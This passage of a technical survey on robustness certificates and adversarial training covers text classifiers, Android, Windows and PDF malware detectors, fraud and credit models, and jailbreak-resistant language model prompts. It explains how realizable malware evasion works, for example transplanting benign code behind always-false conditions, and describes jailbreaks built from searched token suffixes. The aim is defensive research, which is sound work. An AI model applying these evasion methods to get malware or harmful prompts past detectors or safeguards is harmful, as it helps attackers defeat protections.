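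Even that gain comes partly from deleting more words. The fixed-rate method in the table can't certify a radius of more than six words at its 90% deletion rate, however good the classifier is. With a minimum deletion rate of 95%, plain AdaptDel reached a mean radius of 11.58 and 97.7% accuracy on SpamAssassin, close to AdaptDel+. A fixed rate of 95% would have been a fairer comparison for both AdaptDel and AdaptDel+.

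### Bounding the effect of one edit

Voting requires running the model thousands of times for each input. A faster approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the usual constants, defined for norms, don't directly apply to text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived one for edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance). If G is the most that one edit can change the gap between the top two scores, the certified radius is that gap divided by G, rounded down.

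Their classifier turns each character into a vector, combines neighbouring vectors with a convolution, and adds up the results over all positions. The sum makes insertions manageable because shifting the later text by one place doesn't change what it contributes, so only the outputs near the edit matter.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute G with an edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one adds the distance between the old vector and the new one. Suppose one edit adds at most 1.5 to this total, the convolution multiplies the total by at most 0.8, and the final layer multiplies it by at most 0.5. Then G = 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a score gap of 1.5 certifies two edits.

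Ordinary training makes G far too large. On sentences from film reviews, G ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on the norm used for the vectors, and no sentence could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always giving the more common answer scores 55.7%.

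On news topics, their classifier got 74.8% of texts right, and the bound certified 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. Checking every text one edit away, up to 85,686 of them, showed that 62.1% of the original texts were robust to one edit, so the bound missed more than a third of these. The bound took about 0.01 seconds per text, while the full check took 29 seconds for one edit and ran out of time for two. Longer texts were easier to certify. On 50 articles from a fake-news collection, one version certified 75.3% against two edits.

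Among certificates without a sampling risk, only the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues can certify more than one edit, though they state the claim without that limit. Random deletion looks better on accuracy and coverage. CERT-ED, which uses it, reached a radius of two words on at least half of the news texts, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.3%. That radius covers any single-character edit, because such an edit changes at most two words, even when it splits a word or joins two. However, CERT-ED needed 5,000 runs of a much larger model for each text.

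The Lipschitz method also doesn't yet extend to models like RoBERTa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it on networks with a single convolutional layer. Standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. A bound for them would also have to account for the tokenizer, which can turn one changed character into several changed tokens.

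## Malware detectors trained on altered features and tested on working programs

Byte-level certificates apply to detectors that read a file directly. Many other detectors receive only numbers computed from the program, so a defender can train them on altered numbers without altering a program. This takes much less work, but the model may learn to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

### From a program to a vector

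Drebin is a widely used Android malware detector that examines apps without running them. It checks an app for a long list of components, such as permissions, system functions and web addresses, and records 1 for each component it finds and 0 for each one it doesn't. It then adds up the weights of the components present and flags the app if the total is above a threshold.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes a malware detector's first step as a feature mapping φ, which turns a program z into a vector x = φ(z). The programs make up the problem space and the vectors make up the feature space. For images the distinction hardly matters, because an altered array of pixel values is an altered image.

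The function φ, which turns a program into a feature vector, has no inverse. An app that sends one text message can have the same vector as an app that sends thousands, so a vector doesn't identify a single program. Other vectors match no working program, such as a vector that includes a map screen but none of the system functions needed to open it. φ also has no gradient, so an attacker can't calculate which line of code to change the way they can calculate which pixel to brighten in an image.

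A realizable attack has to produce a program that still does what the attacker needs. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on it:

1. Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change. Adding code to a finished app is fairly easy, while removing code may break it.
2. Preserved semantics: the malicious behaviour must survive. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so this comes down to testing.
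3. Plausibility: the result must look like a genuine program to a human analyst.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

They also prove that a program can fool the detector only if some permitted vector does. A proof that the detector resists every vector a working program can produce would therefore guarantee that it resists every working program. But a vector can fool the detector even if nobody can build a program that produces it.

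### Features that the attacker did not choose

Suppose a detector starts each app's score at −1.0 and adds 1.2 if the app sends text messages, 0.5 if it reads contacts and 0.4 if it starts when the phone boots. It subtracts 0.7 if the app has a map screen and 0.6 if it has a calendar screen, because harmless apps often contain them. The detector flags any app that scores above zero. A malicious app that does the first three things and has neither screen scores 1.1. Setting the two screen features to 1 in the app's feature vector lowers the score to −0.2, so the detector no longer flags the vector.

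The attacker gets these features by copying code from harmless apps. The map screen needs its parameters, and the donor app's code for preparing them requests the phone's location, which has a weight of +0.4. The fragment also contains a map server's address, which has a weight of −0.1. The calendar fragment reads contacts, but the malicious app already does that, so the feature doesn't change.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
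|---|---|---|
| Original app | −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Vector the attacker wanted | 1.1 − 0.7 − 0.6 | −0.2 |
| App with both fragments | −0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.1 |
| App with a map fragment that uses fixed coordinates | −0.2 − 0.1 | −0.3 |

Drebin still flags the third version. Pierazzi and colleagues call the location request and the server address side-effect features. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η. The fragments never run, but Drebin still counts them because it analyzes the code without running it. The side effects also depend on the app that receives the code. In an app that didn't already read contacts, the calendar fragment would have added 0.5.

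Pierazzi and colleagues built a real attack this way. They collected code fragments from harmless apps, inserted each into a minimal app to measure everything it brought along, and discarded those whose overall effect was to raise suspicion. For each malicious app, the attack then picked the most useful fragments and placed them behind a condition that is always false when the app runs. The condition is hard for analysis tools to resolve, so that a clean-up tool would not delete the fragments.

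The attack got every malicious app past Drebin, except those on which the transplant software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The attack worked equally well against a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. One fragment of inserted code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features overstated the difficulty of the attack. *DroidBreaker* (2026) later made the search more direct by encoding changes and their side effects in a form that gradient descent can optimise.

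### Training on vectors, testing on programs

Defenders still have a strong reason to train on altered vectors, which are much faster to make than altered programs. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) needed 0.002 seconds to make an altered malware vector by gradient search and 45 seconds to make an altered program. They tested in three areas whether training on the quickly made examples protects against realistic attacks.

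Dyrmishi and colleagues used 17,584 Windows files, half of them malicious, with 24,222 features per file. The detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The realizable attack, AIMED, edits the file itself, breeds the most promising variants with a genetic algorithm, and runs them on an isolated machine to check that they still work. The researchers retrained the forest with examples made from 1,500 malicious files by each of four methods. Two of the methods were genetic searches over feature vectors, and one of those searches had to obey known rules between features.

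| Examples added to the training data | Examples that obey the rules | Correct, unaltered | Correct under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| Gradient search | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| Genetic search without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| Genetic search with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only training on examples generated by AIMED helped. Using 6,000 examples that take little compute to generate, instead of 1,500, made no noticeable difference. Making the feature vectors follow the rules didn't noticeably help either. A vector must follow them to match a real program, but one that follows them may still not match any.

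The results for botnets, networks of hijacked computers, were the opposite. The detector was a neural network that classifies summaries of internet traffic. The attack, FENCE, changes those summaries while keeping related values consistent. Without adversarial training, the networks for three botnets caught 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% of the altered traffic. After adversarial training with gradient search, all three caught 100%, the same as after training on FENCE, even though none of the gradient-made examples obeyed the rules. The paper's closing discussion gives 99.70%, so the exact figure is uncertain. This was an easier test of transfer than the malware experiment, because FENCE searches over feature vectors, as gradient search does. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that FENCE's results can always be turned back into traffic, but they knew of no attack that works on botnet traffic directly.

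The text experiments used a language model trained on either misspellings from the DeepWordBug attack or synonym substitutions from TextFooler. The first figure in each cell is accuracy under TextFooler, and the second is accuracy under PWWS, another synonym attack.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49%; 12.22% | 9.34%; 19.57% | 17.72%; 27.51% |
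| Tweets, offensive or not | 11.56%; 18.45% | 19.20%; 28.01% | 43.21%; 44.95% |
| News topics | 16.07%; 32.37% | 17.29%; 39.87% | 26.14%; 45.72% |

Training on misspellings helped less than training on synonyms in every case, and it still helped less when extended from five rounds to as many as 20. This comparison differs from the other two because anyone can type a misspelling. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these examples unrealistic because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful ones, but a spammer could still use them against a filter without such a tool. Morris and colleagues found that synonym attacks, by contrast, often change the meaning of the text.

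### Direction, size and the features changed

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the unrealistic and realistic attacks changed the same inputs. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. They measured the size of a change as the distance the attack moved the input, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified original example of the attacker's target class.

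| Case | Similarity of direction | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack | Benefit of cheap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Botnet Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Botnet Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Malware, gradient search | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

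For the botnet Neris, the feature that both attacks changed most was the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, gradient search changed nearly all the features, the genetic searches changed mainly byte frequencies, and AIMED also changed many features that describe imported functions.

The malware result fits this explanation well, since the altered-feature examples moved only slightly and in a different direction. The other rows fit less well. The two film-review attacks are as close in direction as those on Neris, and much closer in size, yet training on misspellings brought only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because the synonym examples were more widely spread. Similar direction and size are not enough to predict success. The comparison between rows is also rough, because the text figures come from the model's internal vectors instead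 of input features.

The random forest in the malware experiment has no gradient to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the gradient search on a substitute neural network and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data. The botnet networks, by contrast, trained on new attacks against themselves throughout. This difference may explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it, because the genetic searches don't need gradients and failed too. The study also included only one realizable malware attack, AIMED, so we can't tell from the 95.24% result whether training on AIMED would stop a different attack.

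### Features the malware cannot do without

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) improved feature-space training for detecting malicious PDF files. Some features are conserved, which means an attacker can't change one by itself without disabling the attack. If a PDF runs a malicious script when opened, for example, the path in the file that leads to the script has to stay. The paper's algorithm found eight such features among about 6,000 in one detector, SL2013, and seven among about 1,000 in its successor, Hidost.

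In their training, a simulated attacker starts from a malicious vector x_M and looks for a vector x that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M \rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every conserved feature } i$$

Here f is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets the penalty for changing features. Without the condition on the right, the simulated attacker can delete the script's path, and the detector is then trained to flag vectors that no longer describe a working attack.

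Tong and colleagues tested the detectors with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDFs and checks in an isolated environment that the altered files are still malicious. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Feature-space training | With conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
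| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |

SL2013 and Hidost describe a file's structure, while PDFRate describes its content and metadata. For PDFRate, feature-space training was enough without any fixed features. Converting its numeric features to yes-or-no features also stopped all 100 files, without adversarial training. A detector's resistance to attack can evidently depend as much on φ as on the training method.

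Training on EvadeML gave poor protection against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, got every file past most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. It got none past the detectors trained on vectors with conserved features held fixed. Tong and colleagues altered only the vectors in this test because they considered it easy to add the matching objects to a PDF. Training on a realizable attack is therefore not automatically better than training on vectors, since the detector may learn only the patterns specific to that attack.

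The protection also depends on features other than the conserved ones. Tong and colleagues wrote tags such as "/JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF readers can decode but PDFRate's feature extractor doesn't recognize. This always defeated a detector that used only the conserved features. The version of PDFRate with yes-or-no feature values, trained on all its features with the conserved ones fixed, still stopped 98% of the files. These results cover only PDFs and one retraining method, and Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for yes-or-no values.

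### Training on changes that a program allows

A defender can also restrict training to changes that an attacker could make. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in an isolated environment. An agent learned by trial and error to make malicious reports look harmless. It could add entries or replace details such as file names, but it couldn't remove entries or replace system functions. The detector then trained on the reports that had fooled it, and this cycle ran 15 times.

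A newly trained agent, allowed up to 1,000 changes per report, beat the original detector in 73.8% of attempts and a detector trained by gradient search in 72.2%. Against a detector trained on feasible changes, it succeeded in no attempts with 1,000 changes allowed and in 1.6% with 2,000. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues changed the reports rather than the programs. They estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for the reports. They verified by hand, on a few programs, that the changes can be made without breaking the malware. Their theorem equates the detector's robustness with the failure rate of the best possible agent. Training finds a good agent but can't show that it is the best, so the 0% is a strong test result but not a proof. The result also covers only the listed kinds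 of change.

Training also protects detectors better when the attacks used in it vary more within the permitted changes. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android malware detectors on Pierazzi and colleagues' transplant attack, which picks code fragments greedily. A new attack that used the same collection of fragments but had learned more varied sequences still succeeded 62.4% of the time on average. Training on the new attack instead reduced its success rate to 9.9% and the older attack's to 16.3%. The protection weakened when attackers gained fragments that had not been used in training.

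### Detectors that only grow more suspicious

Adding content is usually the easiest way to disguise malware. A monotone detector defeats this tactic because its suspicion score never falls when a feature increases. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) calls monotonicity a global property because it holds for every input, whereas a local certificate covers only inputs close to one file.

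Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turn this into a guarantee without any distance. Let M be the set of changes available to the attacker, and write P ≤_M P′ if some sequence of these changes turns program P into P′. Suppose that no change in M can lower any feature, and that the score f never falls when features rise. If the detector flags P at threshold τ, then

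$$f(\varphi(P')) \ \ge\ f(\varphi(P)) \ \ge\ \tau$$

so it flags P′ as well. The sequence can be of any length. Two megabytes of added content are covered as fully as one byte, provided that every feature really can only go up. A count of readable strings meets this condition if the attacker can only add strings. The proportion of strings that contain a certain word doesn't, because adding other strings lowers it.

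Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. (Strictly, their proof needs a score that never falls under attack, whereas their definition only requires the score to stay above the threshold. The argument works if the score is the yes-or-no verdict.) Monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out an accurate robust detector, but the proof gives no practical way to find the right features.

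They chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in a file, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one (50% is guessing). The second is the share of 200 malicious files that all eight attacks failed to disguise.

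| Model | 40 chosen features | EMBER features |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9%; 100% | 91.6%; 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0%; 100% | 87.4%; 71.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3%; 99.0% | 97.5%; 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2%; 100% | 92.7%; 73.5% |

Only the monotone models with the 40 chosen features have the guarantee, and it lowered their AUC by 16 to 21 points. The ordinary network with the same features also withstood all eight attacks, though a new attack might succeed against it. On EMBER, monotone models were slightly easier to fool than ordinary ones, because attackers can lower the values of many EMBER features.

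A monotone detector loses accuracy because it can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless, so it also flags any harmless program with at least as much of every feature as a flagged one. According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), an earlier monotone detector for Windows, published by Incer and colleagues in 2018, lost about 13% of its detection rate. Pierazzi and colleagues also criticise its many false alarms. *More Is Never Less* applies the idea to sets of text strings with no fixed vocabulary. Its detector withstands any number of added strings, with a loss of accuracy described in the title as acceptable.

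Attackers can also replace or remove content. Suppose an attacker replaces a program's call to the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls falls by 1 and the count of CreateFileEx calls rises by 1, so the separate counts violate the condition, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to find such combinations from 1,033 examples of attacks. With EMBER features, it reached an AUC of 93.0% and withstood attacks on 96.0% of files, but the guarantee applies only if the examples include every kind of change an attacker can make. Deletion is harder to handle. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone models had the highest proved accuracy against insertions, but models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks.

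## Fraud and credit models whose records must obey rules

Banks and lenders give their models rows of a table, one for each payment or loan application. A row is easier to check than a program because a bank can write down most of the rules that make a row valid. An attacker who breaks a rule risks having the record rejected before any model scores it. A norm ball is defined without these rules, so it can include invalid records.

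### A loan that doesn't add up

Suppose someone borrows $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. With amount A, monthly rate r and term t, the instalment is

$$\frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.01^{36}}{1.01^{36}-1} \approx 332.14$$

If an attacker lowers the loan amount to $9,000 and leaves the other fields alone, the record still shows an instalment of $332.14, but the formula now gives $298.93. No loan has those terms, and a one-line check finds the error. The valid records near the original form a thin surface inside the ball, so almost every point in the ball breaks the formula.

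Categories cause a different problem because they have no values in between. If the lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months, a model typically has one column for each, with a 1 for the chosen term and a 0 for the other (one-hot encoding). A record with 0.9 in the first column and 0.1 in the second matches neither term. Switching from 36 to 60 months changes both columns by 1 and lowers the instalment to $222.44.

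The attacker also controls only some fields. A borrower can ask for a different amount or overstate their income, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that respects such rules. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. For an equation, the penalty is the size of the error, so the $9,000 loan above has a penalty of 33.21. For the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is the excess. A gradient search raises the model's loss while lowering the penalties, recalculates fields that a formula determines, and leaves unchanged any fields the attacker can't control. If the gradient search fails on a record, the attack uses a slower genetic search.

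### One attack, three treatments of the rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the way a robustness test treats the rules affects its result, by running the same attacks with different treatments on four public datasets. CCFD contains card payments with anonymised fields, IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments. On the fourth, from the lender Lending Club, the model predicts which loans will default.

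The main target was a small neural network. The attack was CAPGD, one of the gradient searches from the 2023 paper, with ten steps and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each input. For numeric fields this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues compared three treatments:

- Unconstrained: the attack ignores the rules.
- Filtered: the attack ignores the rules, and a checker then removes the invalid records.
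- Constrained: the program repairs the record after every step, by recalculating the instalment or by rounding one-hot columns back to a single category. A stricter version also freezes the fields that an attacker can't change.

The table shows how many valid altered records changed the network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Filtered | Constrained | Constrained, other fields frozen |
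|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD is missing because its anonymised fields have no known rules to enforce. The 2,832 loans are roughly a tenth of the Lending Club test set, which has about 26,800. The count includes any change of prediction, so some may be good loans that the network newly marked as likely defaults, which no borrower would want.

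Filtering out invalid records can make a vulnerable network look perfectly robust. Zeng and colleagues measure how well a network ranks fraud above honest payments by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of payments that are fraudulent for a random one. On IEEE-CIS, the network scored 0.433 without an attack, 0.075 under the unconstrained attack and 0.433 again after filtering. The score recovered completely because no altered record was valid, so the recovery doesn't show how well the network would withstand a more careful attacker.

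### When limiting the attacker helps the attack

Freezing fields raised the number of valid successes on the Lending Club data and cut it from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS. The reason becomes clear if we separate changing the prediction from keeping the record valid. Dividing the number of valid successes by the share of successes that were valid gives the total number of changed predictions:

| Data | Changed predictions, all fields free | Share valid | Changed predictions, fields frozen | Share valid |
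|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | about 2,830 | 73.2% | 2,832 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | about 198 | 47.4% | 4.3 | 100% |

On the loan data, the attack changed just as many predictions when the fields were frozen. When it could alter them, it sometimes broke a rule, because the repair step for loans corrected only the instalment. Freezing the fields prevented those errors. On IEEE-CIS, the attack depended on fields that the payment company controls, and it could change hardly any predictions when they were frozen. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields a model relies on.

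The budget of 0.1 rules out changes of category. A one-hot column can fall only from 1 to 0.9 or rise only from 0 to 0.1, so rounding always restores the original category. The constrained attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov could therefore never change a card type or a purchase category, although a thief can change the purchase category by choosing another shop.

Zeng and colleagues also tested adversarial training, using the strictest treatment wherever rules existed. The table gives PR-AUC.

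| Data | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| CCFD (unconstrained) | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 |

The improvement on the loans is large, but the ordinary network was weak there, scoring 0.308 when a random ranking would score about 0.2. On two datasets the adversarially trained network did better under attack than the ordinary one did without an attack, so part of the gain may come from better training. The CCFD result is weak evidence either way because the test set contains only about ten frauds. Clipping unusually large or small values, a simple form of input checking, never helped.

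Zeng and colleagues list limitations that include the small number of runs and a budget that doesn't reflect an attacker's costs. CAPGD also can't attack XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that is common in fraud detection, because trees have no gradient. They attacked XGBoost with a random search instead, but only in the unconstrained and filtered tests. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network was the most robust of three models in the unconstrained test and the least robust after filtering, while XGBoost went from least to most robust. A bank would need constrained results to choose between them, but there are none for XGBoost.

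### Training without the rules, testing with them

The 2023 paper concludes that adversarial training with rule-breaking examples is "sufficient" against attacks that obey the rules. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), from the same research group, seems to contradict this, concluding that ignoring the rules overstates robustness.

For the first finding, Simonetto and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neural network for tables on altered records that didn't have to obey the rules, then attacked them with the constrained attack. The figures are the percentages of phishing addresses, bad loans and botnet connections that the networks still recognised, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training.

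| Network | Phishing | Loans | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 12.3; 56.2 | 0.1; 66.1 | 94.0; 97.1 |
| TabTransformer | 8.8; 56.7 | 13.5; 70.8 | 95.3; 95.3 |
| VIME | 49.2; 69.7 | 6.6; 14.7 | 40.8; 94.0 |

The training clearly helps, but calling it "sufficient" overstates the result. VIME still missed most bad loans under attack. On phishing, a genetic search with four times the budget lowered RLN's figure from 56.3% to 40.3%. The experiment also included no networks trained on rule-abiding examples, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better.

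Simonetto and colleagues (2024) tested the same networks against constrained attacks, which follow the rules for valid records, and unconstrained attacks, which ignore them. They counted every invalid record as a failed attack. An RLN network with ordinary training recognised 68.3% of bad loans both without an attack and under the unconstrained attack, but 0.0% under the constrained one. After adversarial training, it recognised 69.5% in the first two cases and 63.0% under the constrained attack. Across the loan models with ordinary training, the correlation between the unconstrained and constrained results was only 0.15, so the unconstrained attack was nearly useless for picking a robust model.

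The findings don't conflict, because one is about training and the other about testing. Let B be a ball around a record and V the valid records inside it. Since V is part of B,

$$\max_{x' \in V} L(x') \ \le\ \max_{x' \in B} L(x')$$

Training that actually lowers the worst loss in the ball B also lowers an upper bound on the loss at every valid record in B. But when a test searches B for the worst loss, it usually ends at a point outside V, the set of valid records, and discarding that point leaves the valid records untested.

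The inequality doesn't explain everything. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) trained with a radius of 4/255 and attacked with perturbations of Euclidean size up to 0.5, so some of the protection extended beyond the ball used in training. This extra protection isn't guaranteed. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, training that took little compute worked for botnet traffic but failed against attacks that edited real malware.

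Adversarial training can also make a model much worse. In the 2024 benchmark, a network called STG detected 53.6% of bad loans under attack after ordinary training, but only 12.1% after adversarial training. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained version detected only 15.6%.

### Budgets in money instead of distance

Both papers by Simonetto and colleagues use Euclidean distance to limit how far an attacker can change a record, although a fraudster has no reason to keep that distance small. Simonetto and colleagues (2024) mention alternatives, including a proposal by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) based on cost and utility.

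Invented prices show the difference. Suppose hiding one's location costs a thief $1 and another stolen card costs $20. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning record x into x′, a budget of B dollars gives the perturbation set

$$\{x' : c(x,x') \le B\}$$

With $10 the thief can hide the location but not change the card, whatever the numerical size of either change. We can also ask whether the attack pays. If v(x′) is what the thief gains when the altered payment goes through, the set becomes

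$$\{x' : v(x') - c(x,x') \ge m\}$$

where m is the smallest profit worth the trouble. Buying another card makes sense for a $412.50 purchase but not for a $15 one. Cutting the purchase to $50 to avoid suspicion is cheap to do, but it gives up most of the gain.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, worked out such a budget for card fraud at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software. After interviewing fraud experts, they assigned each change a cost in points:

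| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of purchase, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A budget of 30 allows a new location, new network details and a fairly large change of amount, but not a new card. A budget of 33 allows a new card number, but no other change alongside it. Melo and colleagues call these values illustrative, and they are in points rather than dollars. Still, a bank's fraud team could debate them far more easily than a distance of 0.5.

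### Changes that spread through totals and counts

Fraud models use values calculated from a card's transactions, such as its number of purchases in a day, its spending in the past hour, and the difference between the current amount and its weekly average. As with programs, the calculation has no inverse. If an attack in feature space raises a daily count from 5 to 12, the attacker has to move seven more purchases into that day, which changes other totals.

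Melo and colleagues therefore change the original fields and then update the totals and counts that depend on them. If a card's spending over the past hour is $1,200, including the current payment, reducing that payment from $100 to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Changing the card number to a new one resets the card's purchase count to 1. Changing the time of a payment is harder, because different purchases may then fall within the past hour or day. For busy merchants, they look up the average total at the new time, and for single cards, they estimate the total with a regression model. They drop the totals that these methods estimate badly.

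The model was a set of boosted decision trees trained on real card payments, using about 250 calculated features. A random search got between 20% and 80% of attacked frauds past it, depending on the budget, and using new cards was especially effective. Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models kept much of their performance. However, adversarial training reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4 to 7%. The model trained against a budget of 30 was the best against small attacks, so a larger training budget isn't always better. The tests covered only the kinds of change in the table.

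These results also cast some doubt on the figure of 4.3 for IEEE-CIS. Freezing treats a field as either free or fixed, but a purchase count is neither. If some frozen fields depend on the fraudster's own behaviour, the fraudster could do more than that test allowed.

### Noise only where the attacker can reach

Randomized smoothing can also take the attacker's limits into account. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies it to records of network connections. A program converts each record to text, and an 8-billion-parameter language model identifies the type of attack, if any. The method adds noise to the numbers before they become text, so the Gaussian theorem applies with the whole pipeline as the base classifier.

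A remote attacker can set the size of outgoing packets but not the number of bytes the server sends back. In the CIC-IDS-2018 data, Li counts 14 of 25 fields as directly controllable and adds noise only to those, so the certificate covers only changes to those fields.

In the first comparison, standard smoothing, which adds noise to every field, did very badly. With LLaMA3-8B, it gave no answer for 68% of the records, compared with 8% for the new method. At a radius of 0.05, it certified 4% of the records, and the new method certified 76%. But the model had been trained with noise only in the controllable fields. For a fairer comparison, Li also trained models with noise in every field. The table gives the share of records that were both classified correctly and certified.

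| Data, LLaMA3-8B | Noise in controllable fields | Noise in all fields, same model | Noise in all fields, matching training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 4% | 5% | 67% |

Most of the 72-point gap on CIC-IDS-2018 came from the mismatch in training. On HIKARI-2021, standard smoothing is better in every respect, because a certificate for all fields also covers changes to the controllable fields. The failure on RT-IoT2022 came from too little training on noise. With four noisy copies of each training record instead of two, the new method certified 76% and standard smoothing 58%.

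As another control, Li took the models trained with noise in all fields and added noise to randomly chosen fields at certification. This certified 72.0% on average, compared with 70.0% when the noise was added to the same number of controllable fields. Restricting the noise to the attacker's fields therefore doesn't reliably make certification easier. The restriction matters because a certificate for randomly chosen fields would cover the wrong changes.

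Even when noise is added to the right fields, it can be the wrong kind. With 200 noisy copies and the main noise level of 0.25, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.46. Flipping a yes-or-no flag in a packet header is a change of size 1, and switching between the three protocols in RT-IoT2022 is a change of at least 0.5. No certificate with these settings covers either change, although Li lists both among the fields an attacker sets directly. Li calls the guarantee for flags conservative because no flag can be flipped within the radius, but an attacker can still send a packet with the flag flipped. Discrete noise for such fields, as in Delattre and colleagues' hybrid method, would let the certificate cover these changes, but Li leaves it to future work.

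## Certificates for language model prompts

A chat prompt can be almost any text, unlike a payment record, which has to obey rules. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays. Others are a plain harmful request followed by a string of odd-looking tokens, often about 20, that a search program found. Most certificates for prompts address this second kind, because a proof can cover a fixed number of added or changed tokens.

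### A filter's verdict or the model's own answer

Smoothing counts votes, but two free-text answers rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* solves this with an oracle, a second model that labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless". The program then counts labels instead of answers. If the oracle mislabels a share ε of the answers, and a share q of the labels are "harmless", the true share of harmless answers is

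$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

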